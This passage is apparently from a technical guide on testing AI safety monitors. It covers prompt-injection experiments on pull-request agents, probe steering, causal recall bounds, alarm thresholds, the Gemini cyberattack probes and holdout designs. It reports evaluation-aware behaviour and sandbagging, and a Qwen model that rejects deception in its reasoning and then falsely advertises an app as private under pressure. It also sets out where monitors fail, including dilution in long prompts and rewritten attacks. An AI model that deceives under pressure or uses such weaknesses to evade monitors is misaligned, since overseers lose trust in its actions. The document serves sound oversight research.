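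In a paired-run experiment, each task has two versions. In the pull-request example, the intervention version includes a file with the planted instruction (H), and the control version has the same file with a harmless sentence in place of the instruction. The team runs both versions many times, starting afresh each time, with the same model, settings and monitor. Because the team decides which runs contain the instruction, no other variable can influence which ones do. Any difference in unauthorised merges beyond chance is therefore an effect of the instruction.

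The same runs show whether the monitor's signals are enough. In the earlier example, signal S is only a symptom of H, and it fires in 80% of runs with the planted instruction and 10% of runs without it. In 100 runs of each version, S should stay silent in about 20 runs with the instruction and about 90 without it. About 10 of those 20 runs should end in an unauthorised merge, compared with about one of the 90. To calculate the overall risk when S is silent, the team still needs to estimate how often planted instructions occur in real reviews.

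The measured effect depends on how the change is worded. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent on every dataset, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. A team that tried only the deployment wording would have underestimated how much the model's belief about evaluation affects its behaviour.

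When each version has few runs, differences between versions can arise by chance. The corrected method of Guan and colleagues therefore selects questions with one group of runs and scores the monitor with another. Scoring it on the same runs would exaggerate the effect, because the selected questions tend to be ones where chance made the effect look larger. A question qualifies only if its estimated effect in the first group is more than 1.96 times the standard error. For example, if the behaviour occurs in 9 of 18 intervention runs, the question qualifies with 3 occurrences in the control runs but not with 4. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, the researchers don't report a result. In the training run with the misleading sandbagging result, this rule excluded everything from about step 600 onwards.

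Paired runs can test only the causes someone thinks to vary. The team could test many possible causes at once by replacing every file the agent opens with a trusted copy. If merges then become rarer, something in the original files was responsible, but the team would need more experiments to find it. If the runs show no difference, that result applies only to the instructions tested, and the agent may also have behaved well because it recognised the test.

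### Steering and removing an internal direction

Some suspected causes, such as an intention to deceive, are states of the model that a team can't insert or delete like a sentence in a file. The team can instead change the activations in which a probe detects that state. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation vector, then

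steering: h′ = h + αv
ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Steering adds α times a direction to the activations, and ablation removes the activations' component along that direction. With activations h = (2, −1) and direction v = (0.6, 0.8), steering at α = 2 gives (3.2, 0.6). Ablation gives (1.76, −1.32), which a probe with this direction would score as neutral.

If steering changes the agent's behaviour, activations along the direction can influence that behaviour, but strong steering may also produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. Ablation that makes the behaviour rarer is better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction. Both tests need a comparison with changes of the same size along random directions, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model does.

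*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives a useful measure of how much a direction matters. Training with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses preferred and rejected answers, had made a model better at relying on the text in front of it. The researchers then steered the untrained model and calculated the share of the improvement that steering reproduced:

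(rate with steering − original rate) / (rate after training − original rate)
= (58.4% − 46.7%) / (75.9% − 46.7%) = 40%.

This overstates what steering could do safely, because steering at that strength changed the model's output more than the researchers' limit allowed. The strongest setting that passed all their side-effect checks reproduced 35%. At a setting between the two, steering helped on 11.7% of items and did harm on 1.5%, while a random direction helped on 1.5% and did harm on 2.9%. The direction had an effect, but it alone did not produce most of the improvement from training.

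Other behaviours respond much less to steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes experiments by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength. It also cites evidence that larger models are not always easier to steer, and that a model may move easily towards one end of a scale but not the other. A team should therefore test both adding and subtracting the direction. In the study of the evaluation marker, changing the activations had less effect than changing the prompt. This is to be expected, since a sentence in the prompt can affect everything the model computes afterwards, while a steering vector changes the activations only along one direction.

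Some of the variation comes from how researchers build and apply the directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same directions for detection and steering, and scales them so that one unit of steering equals the average gap between cases with and without the behaviour. This makes results comparable across layers and behaviours. The paper steers with three of its five kinds of probe, leaving out the two that read a single token, partly because steering changes the activations at every token.

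A good AUROC can't substitute for these tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) checks whether its steering vectors isolate evaluation awareness by averaging their scores over all the tokens of unfamiliar prompts and measuring how well the averages separate the classes. This tests decoding, so it does not establish that the vectors affect what the model does. The paper also plots each AUROC's distance from 0.5, which makes 0.1 look as strong as 0.9. Both values mean the activations contain information about the class, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 ranks the cases backwards, as Jayabahu's probe did when the listener changed from an ally to a rival.

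Even successful steering may not identify what the model uses. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) cites a finding by Venkatesh and Kurapath that different vectors can have equivalent effects on behaviour. The paper's own experiments test whether a vector built from multiple-choice questions pushes the model towards a kind of answer or only towards the label, such as "B", that the answer had when the vector was built. They do this by changing which labels stand for which answers.

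If steering and ablation have no effect, the signal may still be useful for prediction. In the pull-request graph, the hidden instruction influences both the probe score and the merge, but no arrow runs from the score to the merge. Changing the activations along the probe's direction would therefore leave the merge rate unchanged, even though the score gives the monitor information that its other signals lack.

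A null result can also occur because the push was too weak or in the wrong layer, because the model rebuilt the missing information in later layers, or because the behaviour is too rare for the test to detect a change. If the team can rule out these explanations, the result suggests that the signal may become unreliable when conditions change.

### Bounds on causal recall

Paired runs can also measure how well a monitor detects the harm that a particular cause produces. Some of the unauthorised merges in runs with the instruction would have happened without it. The instruction caused the rest, and causal recall is the share of these that the monitor flags. Nobody can observe this share directly, because each run either contains the instruction or lacks it.

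Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive an upper and a lower bound on it. Let p1 and p0 be the merge rates with and without the instruction, with p1 greater than p0. Let T be the observed recall, meaning the share of all merges in the intervention runs that the monitor flags, and let q be the unknown share of those merges that the instruction caused. The formula given earlier for hinted answers provides the smallest possible value of q:

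R = (p1 − p0)/p1.

The observed recall is a weighted average over the two kinds of merge:

T = q · (causal recall) + (1 − q) · (recall on the other merges).

The recall on the other merges must lie between 0 and 1. If it is 0, causal recall takes its highest possible value, T/q. If it is 1, causal recall takes its lowest, 1 − (1 − T)/q. The range between these is widest when q is as small as possible, so setting q = R gives

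max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, T/R).

Suppose 50 of 100 runs with the instruction end in an unauthorised merge, and the monitor flags 35 of the 50. Then p1 = 0.5 and T = 0.7. If 20% of control runs also end in such a merge, the instruction caused at least 30 of the 50. In the worst case, all 15 merges that the monitor missed are among those 30, and causal recall is 0.50. In the best case, the monitor flagged all 30, and causal recall is 1. If only 5% of control runs end in such a merge, the instruction caused at least 45, and causal recall is between 0.67 (30/45) and 0.78 (35/45).

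When neither bound reaches its limit of 0 or 1, the distance between them is p0/(p1 − p0). The bounds are therefore most useful for harms that rarely occur without the cause. In the example with signal S, the merge rate is 50% with the instruction and 1% without it. S fires before 80% of the merges in the intervention runs, so its causal recall must be between 0.80 and 0.82.

The derivation assumes that, apart from the instruction, everything that affects the run and the monitor follows the same distribution in both versions. It allows for the instruction preventing some merges while causing others. More runs would improve the estimates of p0, p1 and T, but unless p0 is zero, causal recall may stay uncertain even with unlimited data.

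With few runs, sampling error in these rates also matters. If none of 30 control runs ends in a merge, the bounds seem to meet at 0.70. But a true rate of almost 10% would produce no merges in 30 runs about 5% of the time. At that rate, causal recall could be from 0.63 to 0.86, even if the other two estimates were exact.

The definition of "caused" is also narrow. In the earlier multiple-choice example, 94% of the model's hinted answers came from following the hint, but in about a quarter of those cases it would have guessed the same answer without the hint. Fu and colleagues' definition excludes these cases because the hint did not change the answer. A team that wants to detect every case in which an instruction influenced the agent's reasoning therefore needs a broader measure than causal recall.

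Fu and colleagues report that Guan, Xie and Baker of OpenAI published equivalent bounds in *Beyond g-mean²*, a research note dated 20 October 2026. Fu and colleagues derived theirs independently and released code for the lower bound six days earlier.

Earlier work used only the upper bound, which is the measure of sensitivity that Guan and colleagues adopted in *Monitoring Monitorability*. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) follows the MonitorBench benchmark in using it as the whole monitorability score. A monitor that flags every run would get a perfect score, because there is no penalty for false alarms. The paper also averages over every question on which the hint has a positive estimated effect, a rule that Guan and colleagues have since replaced.

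### What the lower bound changes

Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained each of three open models in three ways. The first method trained the model on reasoning that explains the role of a hint or other pressure, the second rewarded such explanations, and the third had a copy of the original model with extra guidance score the new model's own reasoning word by word. They then multiplied each bound by the share of harmless intervention runs that the monitor did not flag. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26.

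In one of their examples, an app collects users' data, and the prompt warns the model that not advertising the app as private could hurt downloads and its own promotion. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to pursue downloads through deception, but then promoted the app as private. The three monitors linked the answer to the pressure in one of 12 judgements. After each kind of training, the model's reasoning connected the answer to the pressure, and the monitors made that link every time.

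In one case, which the averages hide, the two scores moved in opposite directions. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one training method raised Qwen3.5-4B's score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the other by 6.22. Someone who saw only the upper score would have reported a clear improvement. This can happen in the worked example above if p0 rises from 0.05 to 0.2 while p1 and the observed recall stay the same. The upper bound then rises from 0.78 to 1, and the lower bound falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The monitor is no better at flagging merges, but more of the merges would have happened anyway. A lower observed recall combined with fewer false alarms could also move the scores in opposite directions, so we can't tell what went wrong from the two scores alone.

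The bounds in this experiment may look tighter than they are. Fu and colleagues ran each version of a question eight times and kept only questions where the estimated p1 exceeded the estimated p0. If the model gives the suggested answer in three of eight runs with the suggestion and two of eight without it, the question is kept with R = 1/3, even though the suggestion may have had no effect. This selection tends to make R too large, which lowers the upper bound and raises the lower one.

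The training could also make the reasoning text less informative. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI avoids strong optimisation pressure on reasoning text to keep it informative. Fu and colleagues train that text directly, and they did not test whether the trained models could hide their reasons when told to evade a monitor.

### Negative controls in past records

Sometimes a team can't run an experiment, for example because it no longer has the old model or can't reproduce the incident it wants to understand. Statisticians have developed methods for finding hidden common causes in existing records, but these methods require assumptions about the variables. None of the monitoring experiments in the earlier sections used the methods below, except in the loose sense that a probe score can serve as a proxy for something the monitor can't measure.

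A negative control is a variable that should be unrelated to the signal unless the two share a hidden cause. Suppose pairs of agents open the same file while working separately, and the team records the signal S from the first agent and both agents' merges. The first agent's signal can't cause the second agent's merge, so if S predicts that merge even after the team accounts for the tasks, something the agents share must explain it.

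This can separate the two systems from the previous section that had identical records, because the second agent's merge rate is different in each:

| Second agent's risk of an unauthorised merge | Hidden instruction in the shared file | S causes merges |
|---|---|---|
| When the first agent's S fires | 24.1% | 5.9% |
| When the first agent's S is silent | 2.2% | 5.9% |

This is possible because of the extra variable and the assumption that the agents can't influence each other. If they can exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, the first agent's reasoning might cause the second agent's merge. A lack of association is also inconclusive unless both agents were exposed to the suspected cause, because a hidden cause that affects only one of them, such as a message in its own memory, would not show up.

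### Proxies and instruments

A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about the hidden cause, and a monitor can use it as another signal for prediction. Suppose the monitor can't read the opened file but knows whether an outside contributor last edited it. Outsiders made the last edit to 90% of files with a planted instruction and 5% of the others. Once H is known, the proxy's errors are unrelated to S or the merge. When S is silent, the risk is then 16.1% if an outsider made the last edit and 1.1% if not, compared with 2.2% across all silent runs. The proxy adds 0.051 bits of information to S, while knowing whether the file contains a planted instruction would add 0.088 bits.

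The monitor's developers need past examples to estimate these risks, but they don't need to know why the proxy works. The proxy would lose much of its value if attackers started planting instructions through the team's own accounts.

Estimating whether S causes merges is harder. Bodik and Thams (2026), in *Extreme proxies for causal identification*, review the conditions that established methods need. One method uses two proxies for H. The first must be unrelated to the merge once S and H are known, and the second must be unrelated to S and the first proxy once H is known. The proxies must also contain enough information about H to reconstruct its influence. Another method uses an instrument, a variable that affects the merge only through S and is independent of the hidden causes.

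Instruments are difficult to find for language-model agents. A team might randomly assign prompts, some of which make the agent write a suspicious phrase more often. Randomization would make the prompt independent of the file, but the prompt could also change the merge rate through activations unrelated to the phrase. The estimate would then mix the phrase's effect with those other effects.

Bodik and Thams propose a method that requires less of a proxy, because it only has to become extreme when the hidden cause does. Suppose each tool call changes two files on average, and other influences, some of them hidden, add between 0 and 30 more files per run when the proxy is not extreme. After 10 calls, an agent has changed between 20 and 50 files, so dividing files by calls gives between 2 and 5. After 1,000 calls, the same division gives between 2.00 and 2.03. We can therefore estimate the effect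 of each call almost exactly from runs where the number of calls is extreme and the proxy is not, without measuring the other influences.

The method depends on large values coming from a single unusual source. If the hidden cause, the proxy and the number of calls all follow normal distributions, an extreme hidden cause can easily coincide with noise that makes the proxy look ordinary. The method also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the cause, so it is unsuited to a yes-or-no target such as the merge. The researchers tested it on simulations and river flow data, so its value for language-model monitors is unknown.

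### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If no suitable control or proxy exists, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong H would need to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the team concludes that S causes merges because the risk is 11 times as high when S fires. Let a be the number of times more common H is in runs where S fires than in runs where it is silent, and let b be the number of times by which H multiplies the merge risk. If S has no effect of its own, the association is strongest when H is present in every run where S fires and in a share 1/a of the silent runs. The largest possible ratio of risks is then

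b / (b/a + 1 − 1/a) = ab / (a + b − 1).

A hidden cause with a = b = 5 could produce a ratio of at most 2.8, so it could not account for a ratio of 11. If a and b were equal, each would have to be about 21.6 to do that. In the worked example, a is 19.5 and b is 50, which allows a ratio of up to 14.2, so the instruction can explain the whole association.

A hidden cause with an effect this large is plausible for language-model agents, because one sentence in a file may be enough to make a rare action common. Researchers in medicine might dismiss such a cause as implausible in their own field.

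For a monitor, the more pressing question is often how far to trust a low average risk. If the average risk in silent runs is 2.2%, and a hidden group makes up a share g of those runs, the risk in the group is at most 2.2%/g. The group can therefore exceed the 20% alarm threshold from the earlier example only if it makes up less than about 11% of silent runs. If it makes up 1%, every run in it could end in an unauthorised merge without contradicting the records.

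By the same reasoning, if no hidden group becomes more than k times as common among silent runs, and the risk within each group stays the same, the average risk can rise by at most a factor of k. For the average to rise from 2.2% to 20%, some group would have to become about nine times as common. In the earlier example, when planted instructions rose from 10% to 40% of all runs, their share of silent runs grew by a factor of 5.4. The limit would have been 11.7%, and the actual risk was 7.3%.

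These calculations can't show whether such a group exists. They are most useful when the team has some idea of plausible values, for example from paired runs that measure how strongly different planted instructions affect the agent.

### Learning from fuller records offline

A variable can be hidden from the monitor but available to the team later. For instance, the opened file may take too long to process before a merge, but a copy remains in storage. The team can then label the planted instructions in a sample of old runs and calculate how much information H would add to the monitor's signals. If it is close to the 0.088 bits in the example, paying for faster access to the files may be worthwhile.

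Fuller records can also correct a bias in the monitor's training data. Suppose engineers used to inspect only runs where they noticed something odd about the file, which included 80% of the runs with a planted instruction and none of the runs without one. They stopped the merge in every run they inspected. The team wants to know the risk if nobody intervenes, but it can't see what would have happened in those runs. Statisticians call this runtime confounding when the variable that led to the interventions is in the records but isn't available when the predictor is used.

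Dropping the inspected runs gives the wrong estimate of the risk. Of the 170 runs in which S fires, 80 contain an instruction, and the engineers inspected 64 of those. The remaining 106 runs have about 8.9 unauthorised merges, a risk of 8.4%, so a monitor with a threshold of 20% would not raise an alarm.

The correction takes two steps:

1. Using the full records, estimate the merge risk for each combination of S and H from the runs that nobody inspected. This gives 50% with the instruction and 1% without it.
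2. For each value of S, average those risks over all the runs, including the inspected ones. When S fires, this gives (80 × 50% + 90 × 1%)/170 = 24.1%.

The final predictor needs only S, and it would now raise the alarm. With many signals, the team would fit one model to predict merges from the full records, then a second to predict the first model's output from the signals available at runtime.

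This works only if the full records include everything that influenced both the inspections and the merges, and if some runs of each kind were not inspected. If engineers had stopped every run with a planted instruction, the records would not show what those agents would have done if left running, and the team would need paired runs in a test environment to find out.

The correction also can't give the monitor information that its signals lack, so the predictor still can't pick out the silent runs with a planted instruction.

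## Setting the alarm threshold and rechecking the signals in use

A monitor trained on the chosen signals produces scores, but the team still has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm and a rule for combining the scores from one review. AUROC can't determine either, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would interrupt half of all harmless reviews.

### The contract for the pull-request monitor

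Gao combines the eight specifications of a monitor into an Operational Validity Contract. Evidence gathered under one contract supports only that contract. If the team changes an entry, it needs new evidence or a reason to think the change makes no difference.

| Field | Entry for the pull-request monitor |
|---|---|
| Target | A completed unauthorised merge, assuming no alarm intervenes |
| Observability | Task text, tool returns, reasoning and calls, but not the opened file |
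| Identity | Reviews that share a planted instruction or a change stay on the same side of the training–test split |
| Timing | After the preparatory calls and before the merge call |
| Unit | One pull request, including all the agent's turns |
| Comparator | A good text monitor with the same visible signals at the same moment |
| Calibration | A threshold set on harmless reviews that played no part in training or selection |
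| Cost | $20 per alarm, $100 per missed merge, plus reading costs and delay |

The identity entry prevents a probe from succeeding just because a test text was also in its training data. If an attacker puts the same instruction in 40 pull requests, a random split would probably put copies of it in both the training and the test data.

A probe that beats the comparator may still not work as an alarm. To claim that it does, a team must also set the threshold in advance and show, on enough new cases, that the alarm keeps false alarms within the limit and catches an acceptable share of the harm.

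### From steps to pull requests

As calculated earlier, a 5% false-alarm rate on each of ten independent turns gives a harmless review a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team would need a rate of about 0.51% per turn. But an odd, harmless task may raise the score on every turn. If false alarms always occurred on all ten turns together, a 5% rate per turn would already keep the chance for the whole review at 5%.

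The team can set the threshold using the highest score from each review, which avoids having to guess how the errors are related. The false-alarm rate is then the share of harmless reviews whose highest score exceeds the threshold.

### Why certifying a 5% rate takes 59 harmless reviews

If the alarm threshold is set at the value that 5% of past harmless reviews exceed, the true false-alarm rate may still be above 5%. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold this way on each one. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%, because chance makes the estimated rate too low about as often as too high. Cross-validation, which averages the estimate over several parts of the data, did no better.

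A more cautious rule is to raise an alarm only when a score exceeds the highest score among m harmless reviews. Let c be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless reviews would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m reviews scored below c. Each does so with probability 0.95, so for independent reviews the chance of a threshold that is too low is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, the team needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.95) = 58.4,

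which means at least 59 harmless reviews. A 10% limit takes 29, a 1% limit takes 299 and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. With fewer, no observed score is high enough to certify the limit, and Gao's procedure then abstains by setting the threshold at infinity.

The minimum sample of 59 harmless reviews gives a very strict threshold. On average, only about 1.7% of harmless reviews exceed the sample's highest score, so the monitor misses harm that a lower threshold would catch. With more data, the team can use a lower threshold with the same confidence. With 93 harmless reviews it can use the second-highest score, and with 372 it can use the twelfth-highest, which about 3.2% of harmless reviews exceed on average.

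The 59 reviews must be independent and come from the same distribution as the reviews the monitor will check. Ten turns of one review therefore count as one review, as do ten near-copies of one pull request. The calculation does not measure how much harm the monitor catches, and the team needs harmful cases to measure that.

A monitor that meets a 5% limit on false alarms can still cost more than it saves. Suppose one review in 1,000 would end in an unauthorised merge, and the monitor catches 64% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of harmless reviews, or about 78 false alarms for every correct one. At $20 per alarm, the monitor would cost about $1,000 per 1,000 reviews and prevent an expected $64 of damage. To break even, the team would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.26%, and certifying that rate takes more than 1,000 harmless reviews.

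### Four monitors with good AUROCs

Gao audited monitors in four settings, using thresholds certified with 95% confidence. In the first setting, the monitor predicts whether a request involves high stakes. In the LASR setting, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an agent receives a tool result containing a hostile instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, agents use business software through a browser, and the monitor predicts task failure.

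| Setting | AUROC | Harmless calibration units | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests (text and activations) | 0.957 | 69 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| LASR (text and activations) | 0.935 | 372 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo (last-token probe) | 0.803 | 100 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo (probe averaged over tokens) | 0.922 | 100 | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench (last-token probe) | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

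The monitors miss cases for different reasons. The high-stakes monitor had only 69 calibration units, so its 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them, and it raised false alarms on just 0.7% of harmless test cases. A larger calibration sample might have let it catch more. That would help less on LASR, where a probe with an uncertified 5% threshold still caught only 74.8%, because the scores of some positive cases overlap with the highest scores of negative ones.

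The token-averaged AgentDojo probe mentioned earlier ranked individual attempts well but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. That result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The last-token probe, which Gao had named in advance as the main one, caught two of the 38.

The false-alarm rate also exceeded the limit at the 10% setting on AgentDojo, where the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time, so the two sets almost certainly differed. The averages also don't show where the alarms occurred. At the 5% setting, all the correct alarms were on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

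The choice of unit also changed the results. When each AgentDojo case had a single attempt, the text monitor caught 35.7% of unsafe cases at the 5% limit. With ten attempts per case and a recalculated threshold, it caught 5.3%. The first figure comes from only 14 unsafe cases, but the drop illustrates why a team can't apply a result from single runs to an agent that retries its tasks.

For ST-WebAgentBench, 23 independent calibration units were too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor never raised an alarm. This made its false-alarm rate zero, which Gao doesn't count as a success.

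A higher AUROC can accompany a worse alarm. Retraining the LASR probe to focus on the low-false-alarm range reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse, so this is evidence against relying on AUROC but doesn't show that such retraining reliably improves probes.

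Activations can still improve a text monitor. Adding them raised detection at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and 11 for LASR. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still about 8 points on the other 762. On AgentDojo, activations added nothing to the text monitor, which had access to the hostile instruction.

Gao is cautious about the samples. AgentDojo had slightly too few unsafe cases, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless test units when the plan required 29. The other two audits were retrospective, because Gao had seen earlier results on those benchmarks. Both planned tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The audit therefore can't estimate how often activation monitors fail in general. It also contains no example of an alarm that met the full contract.

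### Probes for Gemini and very long prompts

A threshold can also fail when users start giving the model longer inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with short prompts, then tested some of them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which the harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

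The simplest probe averages a score over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is +2, but in one of 900,000 it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but long prompts diluted its signal in much the same way.

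Kramár and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, MultiMax, has several scoring heads, and each uses only its highest-scoring token. The second calculates a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
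| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

MultiMax detected nearly all the long attacks but raised many more false alarms. The risk of a false alarm compounds as it does over an agent's turns, because taking a maximum over 900,000 tokens means a harmless prompt has 900,000 chances to contain one suspicious token. One version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of long ordinary prompts. The ten-token windows reduce this problem because a single odd token has less effect. The researchers set all the thresholds on short prompts, which may have increased the false alarms on long ones.

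Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window probe performed nearly as well without that expense, and the researchers selected it for further tests. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of long ordinary prompts.

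A cascade scores cases with a probe and sends only those with intermediate scores to a language model. One cascade had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap in most such comparisons.

The overall error depends heavily on how the team weights different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. Under this weighting, the attention probe had an error of 3.5% and the window probe 2.6%, even though the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the window probe missed 3%. A team therefore needs separate results for each kind of input it expects.

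The work informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to evade detection. The study also covers only what users send to the model, so it doesn't show whether these designs can catch an agent partway through a task.

### Outcomes that the monitor prevents

Once a monitor starts blocking actions, the team loses some of the evidence it needs to check the monitor. If the monitor blocks a merge, for example, the team never finds out whether that merge would have been unauthorised.

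In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, signal S fired in 170, and about 41 of those would have ended in an unauthorised merge. So did 18 of the 830 runs in which S did not fire. Suppose the monitor blocks every run in which S fires. If the team records blocked runs as harmless, the recorded merge rate is 0% when S fires and 2.2% when it does not, and a monitor trained on these records would treat S as a sign of safety. If the team drops the blocked runs instead, S never fires in the remaining runs, so a search for useful signals would discard it.

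Doctors face this problem with risk scores. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of QRISK3, a score that can prompt a doctor to prescribe drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs reduce the patient's risk, so a new score fitted to the outcomes would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. With repeated refitting, the score may eventually stabilize, but at a value that leads to poor treatment. If a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, the stable score might be 30%, which leads to milder treatment and an actual risk of 30%.

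### When untreated cases are enough

A hospital can sometimes ignore the effect of its own interventions by checking only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that this works under either of two conditions. Either way, the hospital must check how often the outcome occurs at each predicted risk rather than the algorithm's overall accuracy, because low-risk patients are overrepresented in the untreated group.

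The first condition, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. In the pull-request example, this would hold if engineers decided which reviews with a 30% score to stop based only on how busy they were. It would fail if they opened the file and stopped the reviews that looked dangerous. If the decision also depends on other recorded facts, the team can compare reviews that match on those facts too.

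The alternative is time-constant selection bias. The untreated cases may differ from the rest, but at each score the difference

(risk without treatment among all cases) − (observed rate among untreated cases)

must stay the same over time. Suppose the engineers stop the riskier reviews at a score of 30%, so that only 20% of the remaining ones end in an unauthorised merge. If that figure later rises to 25% and the difference is still 10 points, the risk for all reviews with this score has risen from 30% to 35%. The team can detect the change without knowing the size of the difference, but it can't verify from these records that the difference is constant.

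Neither condition provides evidence about scores at which the monitor blocks every case. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, a decline in the algorithm's performance generally took longer to detect when clinicians followed the algorithm more closely. When clinicians' trust was highest, the decline went undetected by a method that corrects for treatment by giving more weight to the few untreated high-risk patients.

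### Leaving a random sample untouched

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes a more reliable solution, a randomly chosen holdout group for which nobody calculates the score. This resembles a clinical trial, but members of the group lose any benefit the score would have given them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that patients who were scored but not treated are not a substitute for this group, so the hospital has to create it deliberately.

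They argue that having no holdout group can be the less ethical choice. The group's members are disadvantaged by going without a score, but an inaccurate update affects everyone. A group that is too small also produces an inaccurate score. Under assumptions that include gradual changes in risk, they prove that the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the total cost, or half as much per person.

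Randomising doesn't always speed up detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated a hospital that predicts readmissions and chooses which patients get a follow-up appointment. Random assignment helped when the risk changed under the option clinicians rarely chose, but slowed detection when it changed under their usual option. A blocking monitor rarely lets a high-scoring review continue, so letting a random sample of such reviews continue would add the most information.

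The team shouldn't let a possibly disastrous merge through just to collect data. It can instead sample from low-risk repositories, where it can undo any merge before the code reaches users. It should choose reviews there at random, regardless of score, because a sample of only low-scoring reviews would show which harmful merges the monitor missed but not whether its alarms are correct.

If such repositories have 10,000 reviews a month, a 2% sample contains 200. At the rates in the example, S would fire in about 34 of them, and about 8 of those would end in an unauthorised merge. That is enough to show that S is still a warning sign, but the standard error of 7 percentage points is too large to reliably distinguish a risk of 24% from one of 15%. The result may also not apply to more valuable repositories, which attackers have more reason to target.

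Unlike doctors, the team can continue a software agent's blocked run in a copy of the code server, where a merge has no real effect, much as in a paired-run experiment. This would provide outcomes for high-stakes cases too, if the copy is realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would on the real server.

### Events that call for a new choice

To test which routine updates make a probe unreliable, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four targets on two open models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

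The frequency of these drops also depended heavily on the probe's target. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had such a drop, compared with 8% of those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC again understated the damage. The probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the share of these requests they caught fell by 11.7 percentage points.

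Most of these failures could be repaired because the activations still contained the information, but in a different direction. In a targeted set of tests, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A team that switches to a different model can't count on this repair. Carmichael found that a probe's signal can disappear almost entirely between two sizes of Llama.

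Other events affect the choice of signals through the causes of the harm. The table gives the minimum recheck for each.

| Event | What may change | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Usually little | Threshold |
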